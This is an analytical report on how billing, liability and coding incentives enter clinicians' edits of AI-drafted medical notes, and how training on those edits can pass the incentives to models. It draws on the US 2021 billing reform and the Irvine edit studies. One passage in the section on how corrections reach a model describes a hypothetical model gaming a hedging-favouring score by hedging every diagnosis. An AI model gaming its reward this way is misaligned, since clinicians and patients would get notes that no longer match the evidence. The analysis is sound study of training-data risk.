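# How Professional Incentives Enter Expert Corrections of AI Output

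## What an expert's correction contains

AI systems now write first drafts of documents that a licensed professional has to sign, such as the note after a medical visit, a contract clause or a page of an audit file. A change the professional makes before signing is an expert correction. The term also covers a rating or a scoring rule that a qualified person supplies in response to AI output. Developers value expert corrections because ordinary work produces them, they show where a draft fell short of what an expert would accept, and they can be used to train the next version of the model. But professionals also write for people other than the document's main reader. Insurers pay according to what a medical note contains, lawyers read it after something goes wrong, and inspectors check it. A correction can therefore reflect payment rules and legal worry as well as expertise, and a model trained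 on it can learn both.

An AI scribe, a tool that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, might write that a patient's neuropathy (nerve damage, often felt as numbness in the feet) is "due to" diabetes. The doctor might change this to "likely due to" before signing the note. Edits of this type are common. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the edits in 200 notes from one Californian health system and used this change as its example of a change in hedging, meaning wording that lowers the stated certainty of a claim.

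### Four readings of one word

The doctor may simply be unsure. Diabetes is a leading cause of neuropathy, but alcohol and vitamin B12 deficiency cause it too, and metformin, the standard diabetes drug, can lower B12. If nobody has tested the patient's B12, "likely" is the more accurate word.

Or the doctor may be worried about a lawsuit. Suppose the cause turns out to be B12 deficiency and the patient permanently loses feeling. If the doctor had written that diabetes was the cause, the note would look like a missed diagnosis, whereas "likely" allows for another cause.

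Coding rules also affect the use of "likely", and they differ between hospital inpatients and clinic visits. US providers translate each diagnosis into a code from a national list, and coders work from the doctor's wording. Under CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the doctor's statement that a condition exists is enough to assign the code, whatever clinical criteria the doctor used. If an inpatient's diagnosis is still "likely" at discharge, coders treat it as established. After a clinic visit, they cannot code a "likely" diagnosis and must instead code symptoms, test results or whatever else is certain. RACmonitor's *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*, a trade article on the inpatient rule, urges doctors to document an uncertain diagnosis early if the clinical signs support it. A doctor who trained in a hospital could well have learned there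 that "likely" expresses caution but still lets coders record the diagnosis.

In the clinic, the same word can rule out a code. The classification presumes that diabetes caused certain conditions listed under it, including neuropathy, according to the Journal of AHIMA, a periodical for medical-records professionals. A note that lists diabetes and neuropathy without saying what caused the neuropathy therefore gets the combined code. *Uncertain Diagnosis with Presumed Related Condition in Outpatient Setting* (2021), from the American Hospital Association's advice column for coders, AHA Coding Clinic, takes up a reader's question about a similar case, bleeding "likely due to" an ulcer. A thread on a coders' forum, *uncertain diagnosis with diabetes*, quotes Coding Clinic's position that coders should not assign the combined code once the note words the link as uncertain. A wish to bill more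 would therefore be a reason not to make the edit in a clinic. If coding explains the edit there, the motive is probably compliance, that is, not claiming a link the chart cannot support.

The last reading is habit. Some doctors write "likely" before every cause, as others write in bullet points.

Asking doctors why they made an edit may not show whether the reason was medical or professional. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the same health system, and one of them mentioned this edit. The clinician said "we have to say" likely because "there are always other possibilities". The existence of other possibilities is a medical reason, but "we have to say" sounds like a rule someone else made. The researchers put the remark in a category that combines coding, legal and evidentiary accuracy, and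 it is hard to see how they could have split it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, likewise describe hedging as both a marker of uncertainty and a way of managing risk.

A training set provides less information than an interview because it usually holds only the draft and the signed version, together called a draft-final pair. Guo and colleagues, who studied the edits themselves, concede that changes in the text cannot show whether an edit reflects style, local norms or a clinician's tolerance for risk.

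### Five parts of a correction

It helps to divide what a correction may contain into five parts. A single edit can hold several of them.

- Error repair brings the draft back into line with what happened. Clinicians in the Irvine interviews had to remove a spouse's transplant from the patient's own history.
- Professional judgement changes what the facts amount to. A doctor reads a negative antibody panel and turns a stated muscle disease into a suspected drug reaction.
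- Information the model lacked comes from outside the model's input, for instance a phone call with a colleague or a result that arrived after the visit.
- Personal style covers abbreviations, bullet points and the order of problems, where competent colleagues differ and no reader is worse off.
- Institutional incentive covers what the expert writes because of payment, liability or inspection. One specialist in the interviews had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", and called this medico-legal protection.

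The nearest published scheme is in *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out partly at the scribe company Abridge. It classifies each edit by whether it changes clinical content, whether the model's input supports it (a grounded edit), and whether it reflects a general standard or a personal preference. Edits that the input does not support match "information the model lacked" fairly closely. Jeong and colleagues estimate that, in a collection of 30,000 visits, more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one such edit.

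None of the three axes captures incentives. A "likely" added for legal protection would be classed as a change of confidence level, and a reviewer would then have to label it general or personal. Reviewers find that choice difficult. When three nurse practitioners each judged 25 edits on this axis, they agreed unanimously on 16. The scheme also defines its basic unit as the smallest change that stems from a single intent, but one word can stem from two intents, as the neuropathy edit shows.

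### When an incentive drives the correction

An incentive-driven correction is one the expert would not make if payment, liability and inspection were removed but the reader's needs stayed the same. The definition keeps the reader's needs fixed because the next doctor would still have to treat the patient, so experts would still write plenty of careful documentation.

Two doctors could sign identical versions of the neuropathy note, both with "likely" added, for different reasons. One is waiting for the B12 result and would write "likely" even in a world without courts or insurers, so that edit is not incentive-driven. The other is sure of the cause but adds the word in case of a lawsuit, and would leave it out in that world.

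If a doctor has both a medical and a legal reason for an edit, and either would have been enough, the edit counts as ordinary judgement, because the doctor would have made it without the legal reason. The definition therefore undercounts incentives somewhat. Habits are harder to classify. Suppose a supervisor who feared lawsuits taught the doctor to hedge twenty years ago, and the doctor no longer thinks about it. Removing the legal pressure today would not change the edit, so it seems cleaner to count it as style, although the style has a legal origin.

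An incentive-driven correction can still be true and helpful. An oncologist told Guo and colleagues that consent notes must "list everything, just to be able to bill". By that account, much of the list is incentive-driven, but it can also be a true record of what the patient heard, and a colleague who takes over the case may find it useful.

Incentives can improve accuracy. A doctor who rereads the drug doses only because she fears a lawsuit, and catches a tenfold error, has still fixed a real error. Medical coding rules also encourage accuracy when they require the record to specify which wrist is broken. CDC guidance instructs coders to match each visit to the level of certainty known at the time, which is what an honest reader wants too. Problems arise when the reader and the institution want different things.

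### A simple model of approval

A one-line model makes that point easier to handle:

approval = quality for the reader + w × (what the institution rewards)

An expert approves a draft by doing something the developer can observe: signing it unchanged, preferring it to another version, or rating it highly. The weight w sets how much the institution's reward counts in the decision to approve. At w = 0, the expert approves based on quality alone.

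Suppose a note's total score is its quality plus w times its institutional reward. With invented numbers, a short note scores 8 on quality and 2 on reward, while a padded note scores 6 and 7. The short note ranks higher at w = 0.2, by 8.4 to 7.4, but the padded note ranks higher at w = 0.5, by 9.5 to 9. The order flips at w = 0.4, which is the gap in quality (2) divided by the gap in reward (5). If the padded note were also better for the reader, the incentive would not change the order at any positive w.

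As in the neuropathy example, a developer who sees only that doctors prefer the padded note cannot tell whether w is above 0.4 or the longer note serves readers better and the developer has misjudged quality.

Repairing errors, applying judgement and adding missing information all count towards the quality term when they serve the reader. Style has no term, on the assumption that differences such as one doctor's bullet points and another's paragraphs roughly cancel out over many notes. Incentives do not cancel out, because everyone in a health system faces much the same insurers and courts. Collecting more corrections from the same system therefore improves the estimate of approval but does not help separate approval from quality.

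The model is crude. Many real rewards come in steps (a note either supports the higher price or it does not). The formula also takes quality as given, so it leaves out cases where a doctor reads more carefully for fear of a lawsuit.

### How corrections reach a model

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce example texts, in this case the signed notes. If enough signed notes say "likely due to", the model learns to produce the phrase, along with everything else in those notes, including sentences the doctor didn't edit.

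A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, with one marked as better. A draft and its signed final version convert easily into such a pair. The signed version is marked as better, and training then moves the model towards it and away from the draft. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier work that compares both uses of edits.

Developers first train a reward model to predict human approval, then use its score to train another model. If doctors tended to approve hedged sentences, such sentences will score well even in notes no doctor has seen, so w is built into the score.

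Experts can also write scoring rules, such as one that takes off points for stating an unconfirmed cause. A grader, often another AI model, applies the rules to each output. Incentives can enter here too, because the expert who writes a rule works under the same pressure from insurers and courts. But people can inspect a written rule, unlike the numbers inside a reward model.

In all four methods, the developer trains the model on approval, which is a measurable proxy for how well the output serves the reader. Specification gaming occurs when a model scores well on the stated objective without achieving what its designers intended, and experiments with flawed measures have produced it. For example, a model writing medical notes would be gaming a score that favours hedging if it put "likely" before every diagnosis, including a fracture plainly visible on the X-ray. The doctors themselves would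 not sign such notes. Copying an incentive is a milder failure, in which the model hedges where doctors hedge, even though their reasons may have little to do with the patient.

### What American medicine pays for

In US medicine the "what the institution rewards" term depends heavily on three pieces of payment machinery.

A visit-level code, also called an evaluation and management (E/M) code, grades an office visit by its complexity or the time it took, and sets its price. The visit note is the evidence for the level, and one clinician told Guo and colleagues that a more detailed note makes a higher charge easier to justify.

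Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, sets prices using relative value units. It assigns each service a number of units for the doctor's work, the costs of the practice and malpractice insurance, adjusts them for local costs, and multiplies the total by a dollar amount. Many employers also tie doctors' pay to the work units they generate, so the level of a visit can affect the doctor's own income.

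Under risk adjustment by diagnosis, the payer instead sets a budget or a fixed sum for each patient and raises it for patients whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. Each diagnosis falls into a category with its own factor. For its LEAD payment programme, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, estimates a factor of 1.1837 ($47,616) for cancer that has spread to the lung, liver or brain, and 0.0244 ($980) for diabetes.

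That last figure is the same whether or not the diabetes has chronic complications. CMS's *2026 Benefit Year Final HHS Risk Adjustment Model Coefficients* (2025), which apply to individual and small-group insurance, also give diabetes one factor with or without complications. Under either model, then, writing that neuropathy is "due to" diabetes rather than "likely due to" it brings in no more diabetes money for a patient already coded as diabetic. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the factor for diabetes with chronic complications fell from 0.302 to 0.166 when a new model replaced the old one, according to the coding site HCC Buddy's *Risk Adjustment Model*. The changeover finished in 2026, and CMS proposed to keep the same assignment of diagnoses to categories for 2027, according to MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare. How much a phrase pays thus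 depends on the payer and the year, and an AI model trained on notes written under the old factors would keep their wording after the payments had changed.

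## US medical notes before and after the 2021 change in billing rules

From the mid-1990s until the end of 2020, the price of an American office visit depended partly on how many items of history and examination the doctor wrote down. Medicare dropped the item counts for office visits on 1 January 2021, but the notes did not get shorter on average. The reform is unusually close to a real test of whether billing incentives shaped what doctors wrote, because the next doctor to open the chart still needed the same information.

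Doctors wrote most of these notes before AI scribes were common. The notes matter for AI because they fill the archives where a developer would look for examples of good documentation, and because many of the doctors who now correct AI drafts learned to write this way.

### Payment by the item

The agency that runs Medicare issued documentation guidelines in 1995 and a more detailed set in 1997. Many doctors found the 1997 set too complicated, and from April 1998 they could use whichever set was more advantageous, according to *HCFA’s E/M Documentation Guidelines*, a trade account of the rules. Both sets graded a visit on the patient's history, the examination and the medical decision making, meaning how hard it was to reach a diagnosis and choose a treatment. To bill for a visit at a given level, a doctor had to reach that level on two or all three of these, depending on the type of visit.

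The *1997 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* set out four levels of patient history. A note had to meet every requirement for a level to qualify for it.

| Grade of history | Details of the present illness | Body systems reviewed | Past, family and social history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem focused | 1 to 3 | none | none |
| Expanded problem focused | 1 to 3 | 1 | none |
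| Detailed | 4 or more | 2 to 9 | 1 item |
| Comprehensive | 4 or more | 10 or more | items from 2 or 3 areas |

The third column is the "review of systems", which consists of questions about symptoms in up to 14 body systems. Suppose a patient returns with a sore knee. The doctor records where it hurts, how badly, since when and what makes it worse, which counts as four details. She adds that the patient had a knee operation years ago and does not smoke, which covers two areas of background. If she has asked only about the knee, the history is still in the second row. But the guidelines let her write up the systems with relevant findings and cover the rest with one statement that all other systems were negative, which raises the history to the top grade. She must review at least ten systems before writing that statement, but a reader cannot tell from it whether she did.

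Examinations worked similarly. The top grade of general examination required at least two listed items in each of nine body areas. The guidelines left the extent of the examination to clinical judgement, so a doctor did not have to check the ears of a patient with a sore knee. But a doctor who checked them, or recorded having checked them, could support a higher price.

### Templates and copied text

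Electronic records made these items easy to supply. A template can fill in a complete normal examination with one click, and a copy command can carry yesterday's note into today's. In *It’s time to change our documentation philosophy*, Rodríguez-Fernández, Loeb and Hier (2022) blame both the rules, which paid American doctors more for longer notes, and the software, which made it too easy to lengthen them.

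Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, analysed 2.7 million notes by 6,228 authors at Oregon Health & Science University. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Redundancy, the share of a note's words that repeated the same author's previous note on that patient, rose from 47.9% to 58.8% over the same period. Multiplying length by redundancy suggests that a typical note gained about 55 new words and about 185 repeated ones, but this estimate is rough because the researchers could compute redundancy for fewer than half of the notes. The study covered a single centre, but University of Pennsylvania researchers also found that half of the words in notes on 1.96 million patients duplicated earlier notes, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic Research shows note bloat increased by 8%*.

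In 2018 the Oregon clinicians typed 29% of the average note. Templates supplied 56% and copying 15%. Hospital notes can contain far more copied text. Wang, Khanna and Najafi analysed 23,630 inpatient notes by 460 clinicians. According to a summary of the study by ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, clinicians had typed 18% of the text in a typical note, copied 46% and imported 36%.

The billing rule's item counts did not change between 2009 and 2018, so the rule alone cannot explain a 60% rise in note length. A more plausible explanation is that the rule gave doctors a reason to add text throughout that period, while software made adding it steadily easier. Rule and colleagues also found that notes for level 4 visits were 28% longer than notes for level 3 visits, after adjusting for the year, the author's experience and whether the patient was new. Higher payment for level 4 visits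 could account for this difference, but so could sicker patients, who need longer notes.

### Examinations that observers did not see

A long note may still be accurate, but checking it requires someone to observe the visit. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers with audio recorders follow emergency residents (doctors still in specialist training) at two teaching hospitals. The researchers told the residents that the study was about how residents take histories and examine patients. When the researchers revealed that they had been checking the notes, three of the twelve residents withdrew, leaving nine residents and 180 visits.

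The notes listed a median of 14 systems in the review of systems, but the recordings included discussion of a median of five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes. Much of the gap comes from the statement that all other systems were negative, which residents used in 55% of the notes. Without that statement, the share confirmed rises to 54%. For physical examinations, observers confirmed 53% of the systems for which the note described something they could have seen.

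The unconfirmed entries were mostly for examinations less relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. This pattern is consistent with residents examining patients for clinical reasons but completing the form for some other reason. Berdahl and colleagues did not collect billing codes, so the study cannot show that payment was that reason. Supervising doctors also signed the notes and may have done some of the examinations that observers did not see.

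### Defensive documentation

Doctors also write notes to protect themselves from complaints, lawsuits and sanctions. This is called defensive documentation, and a billing reform does not remove the reason for it. *Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 qualitative studies of how clinicians change their work for fear of litigation or complaints. Clinicians mentioned extra documentation more often than any other change, including extra tests and treatments. "You write screeds and screeds to cover yourself," said a participant in a study of New Zealand midwives.

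Only one of the 17 studies came from the United States, and ten concerned obstetrics or midwifery, so the review is a weak guide to how much of an American clinic note is defensive. It also complicates the idea that lawsuits cause defensive notes. Few clinicians cited a case of their own, and their fear was mostly diffuse, fed by hearsay and a sense that colleagues or employers would not back them. Danish family doctors described long lists of negative findings as defensive but also blamed government demands for quality data, so such lists can evidently arise without American billing rules.

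### The reform as a natural experiment

Since January 2021, doctors have set the billing level of an office visit by either medical decision making or the total time they spend on the visit that day. Decision making now depends on the problems addressed, the data reviewed and the risk of complications. In neurology examples from Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues, starting one drug for migraine is low complexity, while new seizures that call for imaging and a change of medication are moderate. Palmetto GBA, a Medicare contractor, explains in *Physician Fee Schedule Payment for Office and Outpatient Evaluation and Management Visits* that doctors still take a history and examine the patient as far as is medically appropriate, but the extent of either no longer affects the level. AAPC's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* quotes the rule, in which CMS called the old count of body systems "clinically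 outdated."

If the item counts had been keeping notes long, notes should have become shorter after the change. Apathy and colleagues checked this with usage data from Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic records, on 303,547 doctors and other clinicians at 389 organisations between September 2020 and April 2021. Apathy (2022), in *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes*, reported that billing changed at once. Level 3 visits fell by roughly two and a half percentage points, while level 4 visits rose by about one point. Level 5, the highest, rose by nearly two points, to more than a fifth above its earlier share. Average note length and time spent in the record did not change. Dermatologists' billing changed most, with level 4 rising from 22% of their visits to 34%, according to Penn LDI, the health-economics institute where Apathy worked.

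The higher billing levels are not evidence of upcoding (billing for more than the care supports), because the old counting rules may have underpaid difficult visits with short notes. Billing changed more than the notes did, probably because an organisation can change its billing centrally, by instructing coders or altering software, whereas shorter notes require thousands of doctors to write differently.

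Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, followed 18,392 physicians on a rival system, Cerner, for longer. Between autumn 2020 and autumn 2021, writing time per visit fell by 6.6 seconds in orthopaedics and 16.2 seconds in internal medicine, with cardiology and family medicine in between. The fall in internal medicine was less than 5% of a six-minute task, and writing time had already been gradually declining before the reform. But CMS had forecast a saving of only 19 seconds, so it evidently did not expect the counts to take up much writing time. Templates would explain why, since a doctor who can fill in 14 systems with one click saves almost no time by leaving them out.

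Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 primary care physicians at the University of California San Francisco in 2022. In the survey, 84% reported spending less time and effort on the review of systems, 41% reported spending less on the history and examination, and 27% reported spending more on the assessment and plan, which records the doctor's reasoning. The 56 physicians who had also answered in 2020 rated their documentation on a ten-point scale from billing to patient care, and the average rose from 5.7 to 6.3. Physicians' sense of relief did not correspond to the change in their measured writing time. The university had also trained its doctors in the new rules, and the American Medical Association, which developed the changes, funded the survey.

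### Why the notes stayed long

One explanation is habit. For 25 years doctors learned that a complete note lists everything, and many kept writing such notes after payment stopped depending on it. Apathy leans toward this explanation in a post for Penn LDI, suggesting that note-writing styles built up over years may take longer to change.

Older data from Oregon offer some support. Rule and colleagues found that, among people writing notes in the same year, those who had joined the hospital later wrote longer ones, by 1.8% for each year, or about 26% between a 2005 arrival and a 2018 arrival. Arrival date should matter little if doctors merely adapted to current conditions, so the pattern looks like people keeping the style they started with, although Rule and colleagues call its causes unclear.

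The objection that the follow-up is too short is weaker now than in 2022, when it was fair because the data stopped four months after the change. Epic Research's *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain Bloated* extends to April 2023. According to Healthcare Dive, the study found that average length across 1.7 billion notes rose from 4,628 characters in 2020 to 5,002 in 2023, while clinicians spent 11.1% less time writing. *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes* (Frayha, November 2025) still treats long notes as a current problem.

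The pandemic complicates these comparisons. Both halves of Apathy's study period fall within it, so the pandemic would have hidden a large drop only if visits that winter differed greatly from visits the previous autumn. It is a bigger problem for Epic's baseline, which begins in May 2020, when many visits took place by video and doctors could examine little. Some of the later growth may come from doctors recording examinations again, and a comparison with 2019 might give a different result.

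Fear of liability predicts the result well, because the reform did not change malpractice law. But longer notes may not protect doctors. Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues warn that templates that record unperformed examinations as normal make lawsuits more likely, so a doctor concerned only with lawsuits would delete those lines. Doctors may still believe that longer notes protect them, which would fit the diffuse fear that Lorenc and colleagues describe.

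Shorter templates and less copying are the best-supported explanations for shorter notes. *I had not time to make it shorter*, an analysis of 130,079 physicians in early 2021, identified 22,440 who shortened their notes. In Apathy's preliminary figures, shorter templates accounted for 55% to 64% of the net decrease, and less copying for a further 27% among writers of long notes. Epic Research also found that organisations that cut back on both templates and copying shortened their notes. But *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, a study of 60,127 notes elsewhere, found that the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022.

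Templates and habit largely overlap as explanations, because much of the habit is built into the templates. If a doctor made a template in 2015 to meet the item counts in the old billing rules, it will keep producing the same text even if the doctor has forgotten those counts or disagrees with them. It stops only when someone makes the effort to remove it.

For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 surgeons and other clinicians at one teaching hospital and spent about 100 hours observing there between September 2024 and February 2025. By then the reform had covered all settings, not only offices, for more than a year (Robeznieks 2025, *E/M changes have led to more clinically meaningful documentation*). Yet a surgeon who had written standard templates said they had to include "a certain number of physical exam systems",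 and called the rules arbitrary. The templates are left over from the old rules if they predate 2023; otherwise, the surgeon was mistaken about the current ones. Lee and colleagues report that some clinicians believed they had to document by body system for services that have no such requirement.

Other demands on the note also remained, and some grew. Federal law gave patients prompt access to their notes from April 2021, and the evidence on whether access makes notes longer is mixed. *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, a review, describes two studies that found longer notes and one that found a long-run decline in length. Payment by diagnosis still gives organisations a reason to record more diagnoses.

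The new billing rule also gives doctors a reason to add certain kinds of text. Coleska, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*, studied five emergency departments after the 2023 extension and found that level 4 visits rose by about seven percentage points. They explain that a minor injury may now reach a higher level if the doctor records why she ordered no imaging, or that she considered a narcotic and decided against it. The departments gave staff ready-made phrases to help them adjust. New text could therefore have replaced old text without changing the average length of notes.

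The large studies cannot settle this because they measured characters and minutes, not the notes' content. *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (Medical Xpress, 2022) summarises an editorial that made a similar point about Apathy and colleagues' study, whose data cannot show why note length held steady. The habit explanation still holds in a narrower form: text that a rule once paid for can persist through templates, copying and mistaken beliefs about what payers require. How much of today's average note consists of such text is unknown.

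### Old notes and older experts as a standard

A developer who uses notes from 2019 as examples of good writing also uses their item counts as examples. A model trained to reproduce those notes could learn that a visit for a sore knee calls for a review of 14 body systems. If the notes resemble the ones Berdahl and colleagues checked, it could also learn to record examinations that nobody performed. Discarding everything written before 2021 would help only partly, because templates carried old text into later notes and the new rule created its own incentives.

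A doctor who trained in 2005 may find a short AI draft incomplete out of habit, without thinking about money. Because one national rule taught this habit to a whole generation of doctors, it biases many ratings in the same direction, and adding more raters from that generation will not reveal the bias. The assumption in the simple model of approval that differences in style roughly cancel out therefore does not hold for this habit.

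Using younger raters would not easily solve the problem. In Oregon, residents and fellows wrote notes 26% longer than those of other authors, although less of their text was repeated. Newer doctors are also learning the new billing rule in training. *Teaching the New Ways* (Zapolsky, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) justifies retraining emergency residents partly by the money at stake, since the 2023 changes should affect roughly 85% of the relative value units in emergency care.

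A long note is not necessarily bad. It is worth recording that a patient reported no chest pain if the doctor asked about it and a colleague might need the answer. Raters who check each line for both conditions will give a developer better information than raters who judge whether the note looks complete.

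## Clinicians' edits of AI-drafted notes at one university health system

When a doctor uses an AI scribe, the record system keeps the draft as well as the signed note, so researchers can see what the doctor changed. For notes written from scratch or from a template, they can see only the signed version. The University of California, Irvine, has piloted two commercial scribes in its clinics since late 2023. An informatics group there published three studies of the results in 2026, which also supplied the neuropathy example. The group sorted edits by content in one study, counted hedging words in another, and asked clinicians why they edit in the third.

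### What clinicians changed

For the content analysis, Guo and colleagues sampled 200 edited notes written between September 2024 and August 2025 by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Software compared each draft with its signed version word by word and marked 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements in 314 note sections. Isolated words are hard to interpret, so the researchers widened each change to the smallest run of whole sentences that contained it, which they called an edit unit. The sample yielded 713 edit units.

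Eight coders then gave each unit every label that applied from a list of 11. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40.0% of units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 29 units, or 4.1%, involved certainty or hedging. The coders' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.568 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure is an average over all the labels, so it does not show how reliably the coders recognised hedging.

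The labels describe what an edit is about, not why someone made it, so the 4.1% doesn't measure the share of edits that incentives explain. The codebook's example of a diagnosis edit changes "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". The longer phrase helps the next neurologist, but it also supports a more specific billing code. If a doctor adds a line about a scan she considered but decided against, the coders would label it a test edit even if she wrote it for an insurer. Most incentive-driven corrections could therefore be labeled as edits to clinical facts.

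Some of the 29 certainty edits may simply have made the notes more accurate. One clinician changed "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease", which might reflect the limits of the examination or protect the clinician if disease is found later. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so even an edit to a drug dose may not have corrected an error.

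### How the hedging study counted

Zhou and colleagues analyzed a much larger set, 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections, and relied on software throughout. The software first matched sentences in the draft to sentences in the signed note by similarity. A pair that scored 97 or more counted as unchanged, and a pair between 75 and 97 counted as a replacement. A draft sentence with no match at 75 or above counted as deleted, and an unmatched sentence in the final note counted as inserted.

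The main results cover only replacements. Clinicians replaced 52,542 sentences, deleted 216,199 and inserted 165,939, so replacements make up about one in eight of these edits. The main analysis excludes thorough rewrites because they register as a deletion plus an insertion. It may also miss the smallest edits, since adding "likely" to a long sentence changes so little text that the two versions can score above 97 for similarity. On a common character-based measure, this would happen once the sentence passed roughly 110 characters.

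The software searched the replaced text for 536 hedging terms from two earlier word lists. The table shows how many sections contained at least one of these terms before and after editing.

| | Hedge after editing | No hedge after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge before editing | 1,953 | 3,135 |
| No hedge before editing | 4,803 | 52,920 |

Sections that went from no hedging to some outnumbered those that lost all their hedging by about three to two. But most of the apparent growth in hedging comes from clinicians writing more. They lengthened the replaced passages from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. Total hedging terms rose by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, while the number of words rose by 43%, so the rate only went from about 2.9 hedges per 100 words to 3.0. In the 9,891 sections that contained a hedge before or after editing, the rate fell slightly, from about 5.5 to 5.3.

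Three reviewers had labelled each term on the list as expressing uncertainty (+1), certainty (−1) or neither (0). A section's score, which measures the direction of its edits, is the total for the terms added minus the total for the terms removed. Changing "has pneumonia" to "likely has pneumonia" scores +1, and so does deleting "definitely". Of the 6,568 sections with a hedging edit that could be scored, 3,440 moved towards uncertainty, 2,516 towards certainty and 612 in neither direction.

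The word list has 386 terms for uncertainty and 46 for certainty. This imbalance biases the score when edits make the text longer, because added words are more likely to include one of the 386 than one of the 46. Without added length it does not, since removing "likely" counts as much as adding it. The list also includes "or" and "if", which appear in eight of the ten most common substitutions. An instruction to return if the pain gets worse therefore counts as containing a hedge. The most common substitution, "likely" to "possibly", weakens the claim but should score zero because both words express uncertainty.

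The two text studies agree more closely than their main figures suggest. Human coders found 29 certainty edits, which affected at most 29 of 314 sections (9%), and Zhou and colleagues' software found a hedging edit in 10.5%. The agreement may be partly coincidental, because the software counted "or" as a hedge and ignored inserted sentences.

Individual habits could also affect the totals. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, studied how 241 clinicians at Irvine replaced everyday language with medical terms. Of the 207 with enough notes to classify, 28 were heavy editors, who cut an average of 133 everyday terms, compared with about 17 for the typical clinician. Editing style did not differ significantly between groups of specialties. Zhou and colleagues did not adjust for who made each edit,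 so their statistical tests treat a thousand sections edited by one clinician who habitually hedges as a thousand separate observations.

### What clinicians gave as their reasons

For the third study, Guo and colleagues invited 99 clinicians who had used the scribe in more than 50 visits or were active in medical informatics. Thirty accepted, half of them in primary care, and each received a $50 gift card for a 45-minute interview in early 2026. The pool mostly excluded clinicians who had tried the scribe and given up on it. Two interviewees also checked the findings, and their initials match those of two co-authors.

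The interviewers showed each clinician example edits from the earlier work, including changes in certainty, and asked about the reasons for them. Some of the reported motives are therefore one clinician's interpretation of another's edit. The examples also introduced the subject of hedging before any clinician had raised it.

Twenty-five of the 30 clinicians gave reasons that the researchers filed under coding, legal and evidentiary accuracy, but that category also covers a doctor who adds "likely" simply because the evidence is incomplete. The paper cites participants by number for many of its statements, which allows a rough breakdown. It cites about eight clinicians on billing, coding or an insurer's approval. It cites 17 on edits that match certainty to the evidence or reduce liability and confusion, but only two on hedging as a form of protection. These citations are not a full tally,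 and other interviewees may have said similar things.

The billing motives are more concrete than the legal ones. One specialist documents how ill patients are "specifically for billing and coding purposes", so that the expected number of deaths is high enough when reviewers compare it with the actual number. A neurosurgeon said notes may have to "satisfy several criteria before the insurance company would approve an operation", such as a minimum number of weeks of physical therapy. Another clinician records treatments that were discussed but rejected, because "talking about things that are not done is still time we spent", and the price of a visit can depend on the time spent.

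Some of these cases meet the test for an incentive-driven correction more clearly than others. The specialist who documents severity gives no other purpose, so by that account the edit qualifies. The neurosurgeon's edit is less clear, because a colleague would also want to know whether physical therapy had failed before someone operated. A record of rejected treatments can also keep the next doctor from proposing them again.

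Even the edit with the clearest legal motive also has a medical reason. The specialist who writes "low suspicion for lupus" wanted protection "in case it turns out differently", but if it could turn out differently, "low suspicion" is also more accurate. Doctors' accounts of their motives may be wrong in either direction. They might prefer to describe a defensive habit as good medicine, or they might give the legal reason they learned in hospital training for an edit they would have made anyway.

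### Evidence that the drafts were overconfident

Clinicians would add hedges for purely medical reasons if the scribe had left them out, and several interviewees described such omissions. One said, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive." Another found that the scribe recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless the doctor said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it.

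Outside evidence supports the clinicians' edits. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. AI reviewers compared the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts and kept only the errors they could not explain away. Of the 618 remaining findings, 32 were planned tests recorded as already done, and 14 were options under discussion recorded as prescriptions or orders. One note recorded a choice between two antibiotics as prescriptions for both. The findings include some duplicates, and the totals depend heavily on how strict the reviewers are, but a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12.

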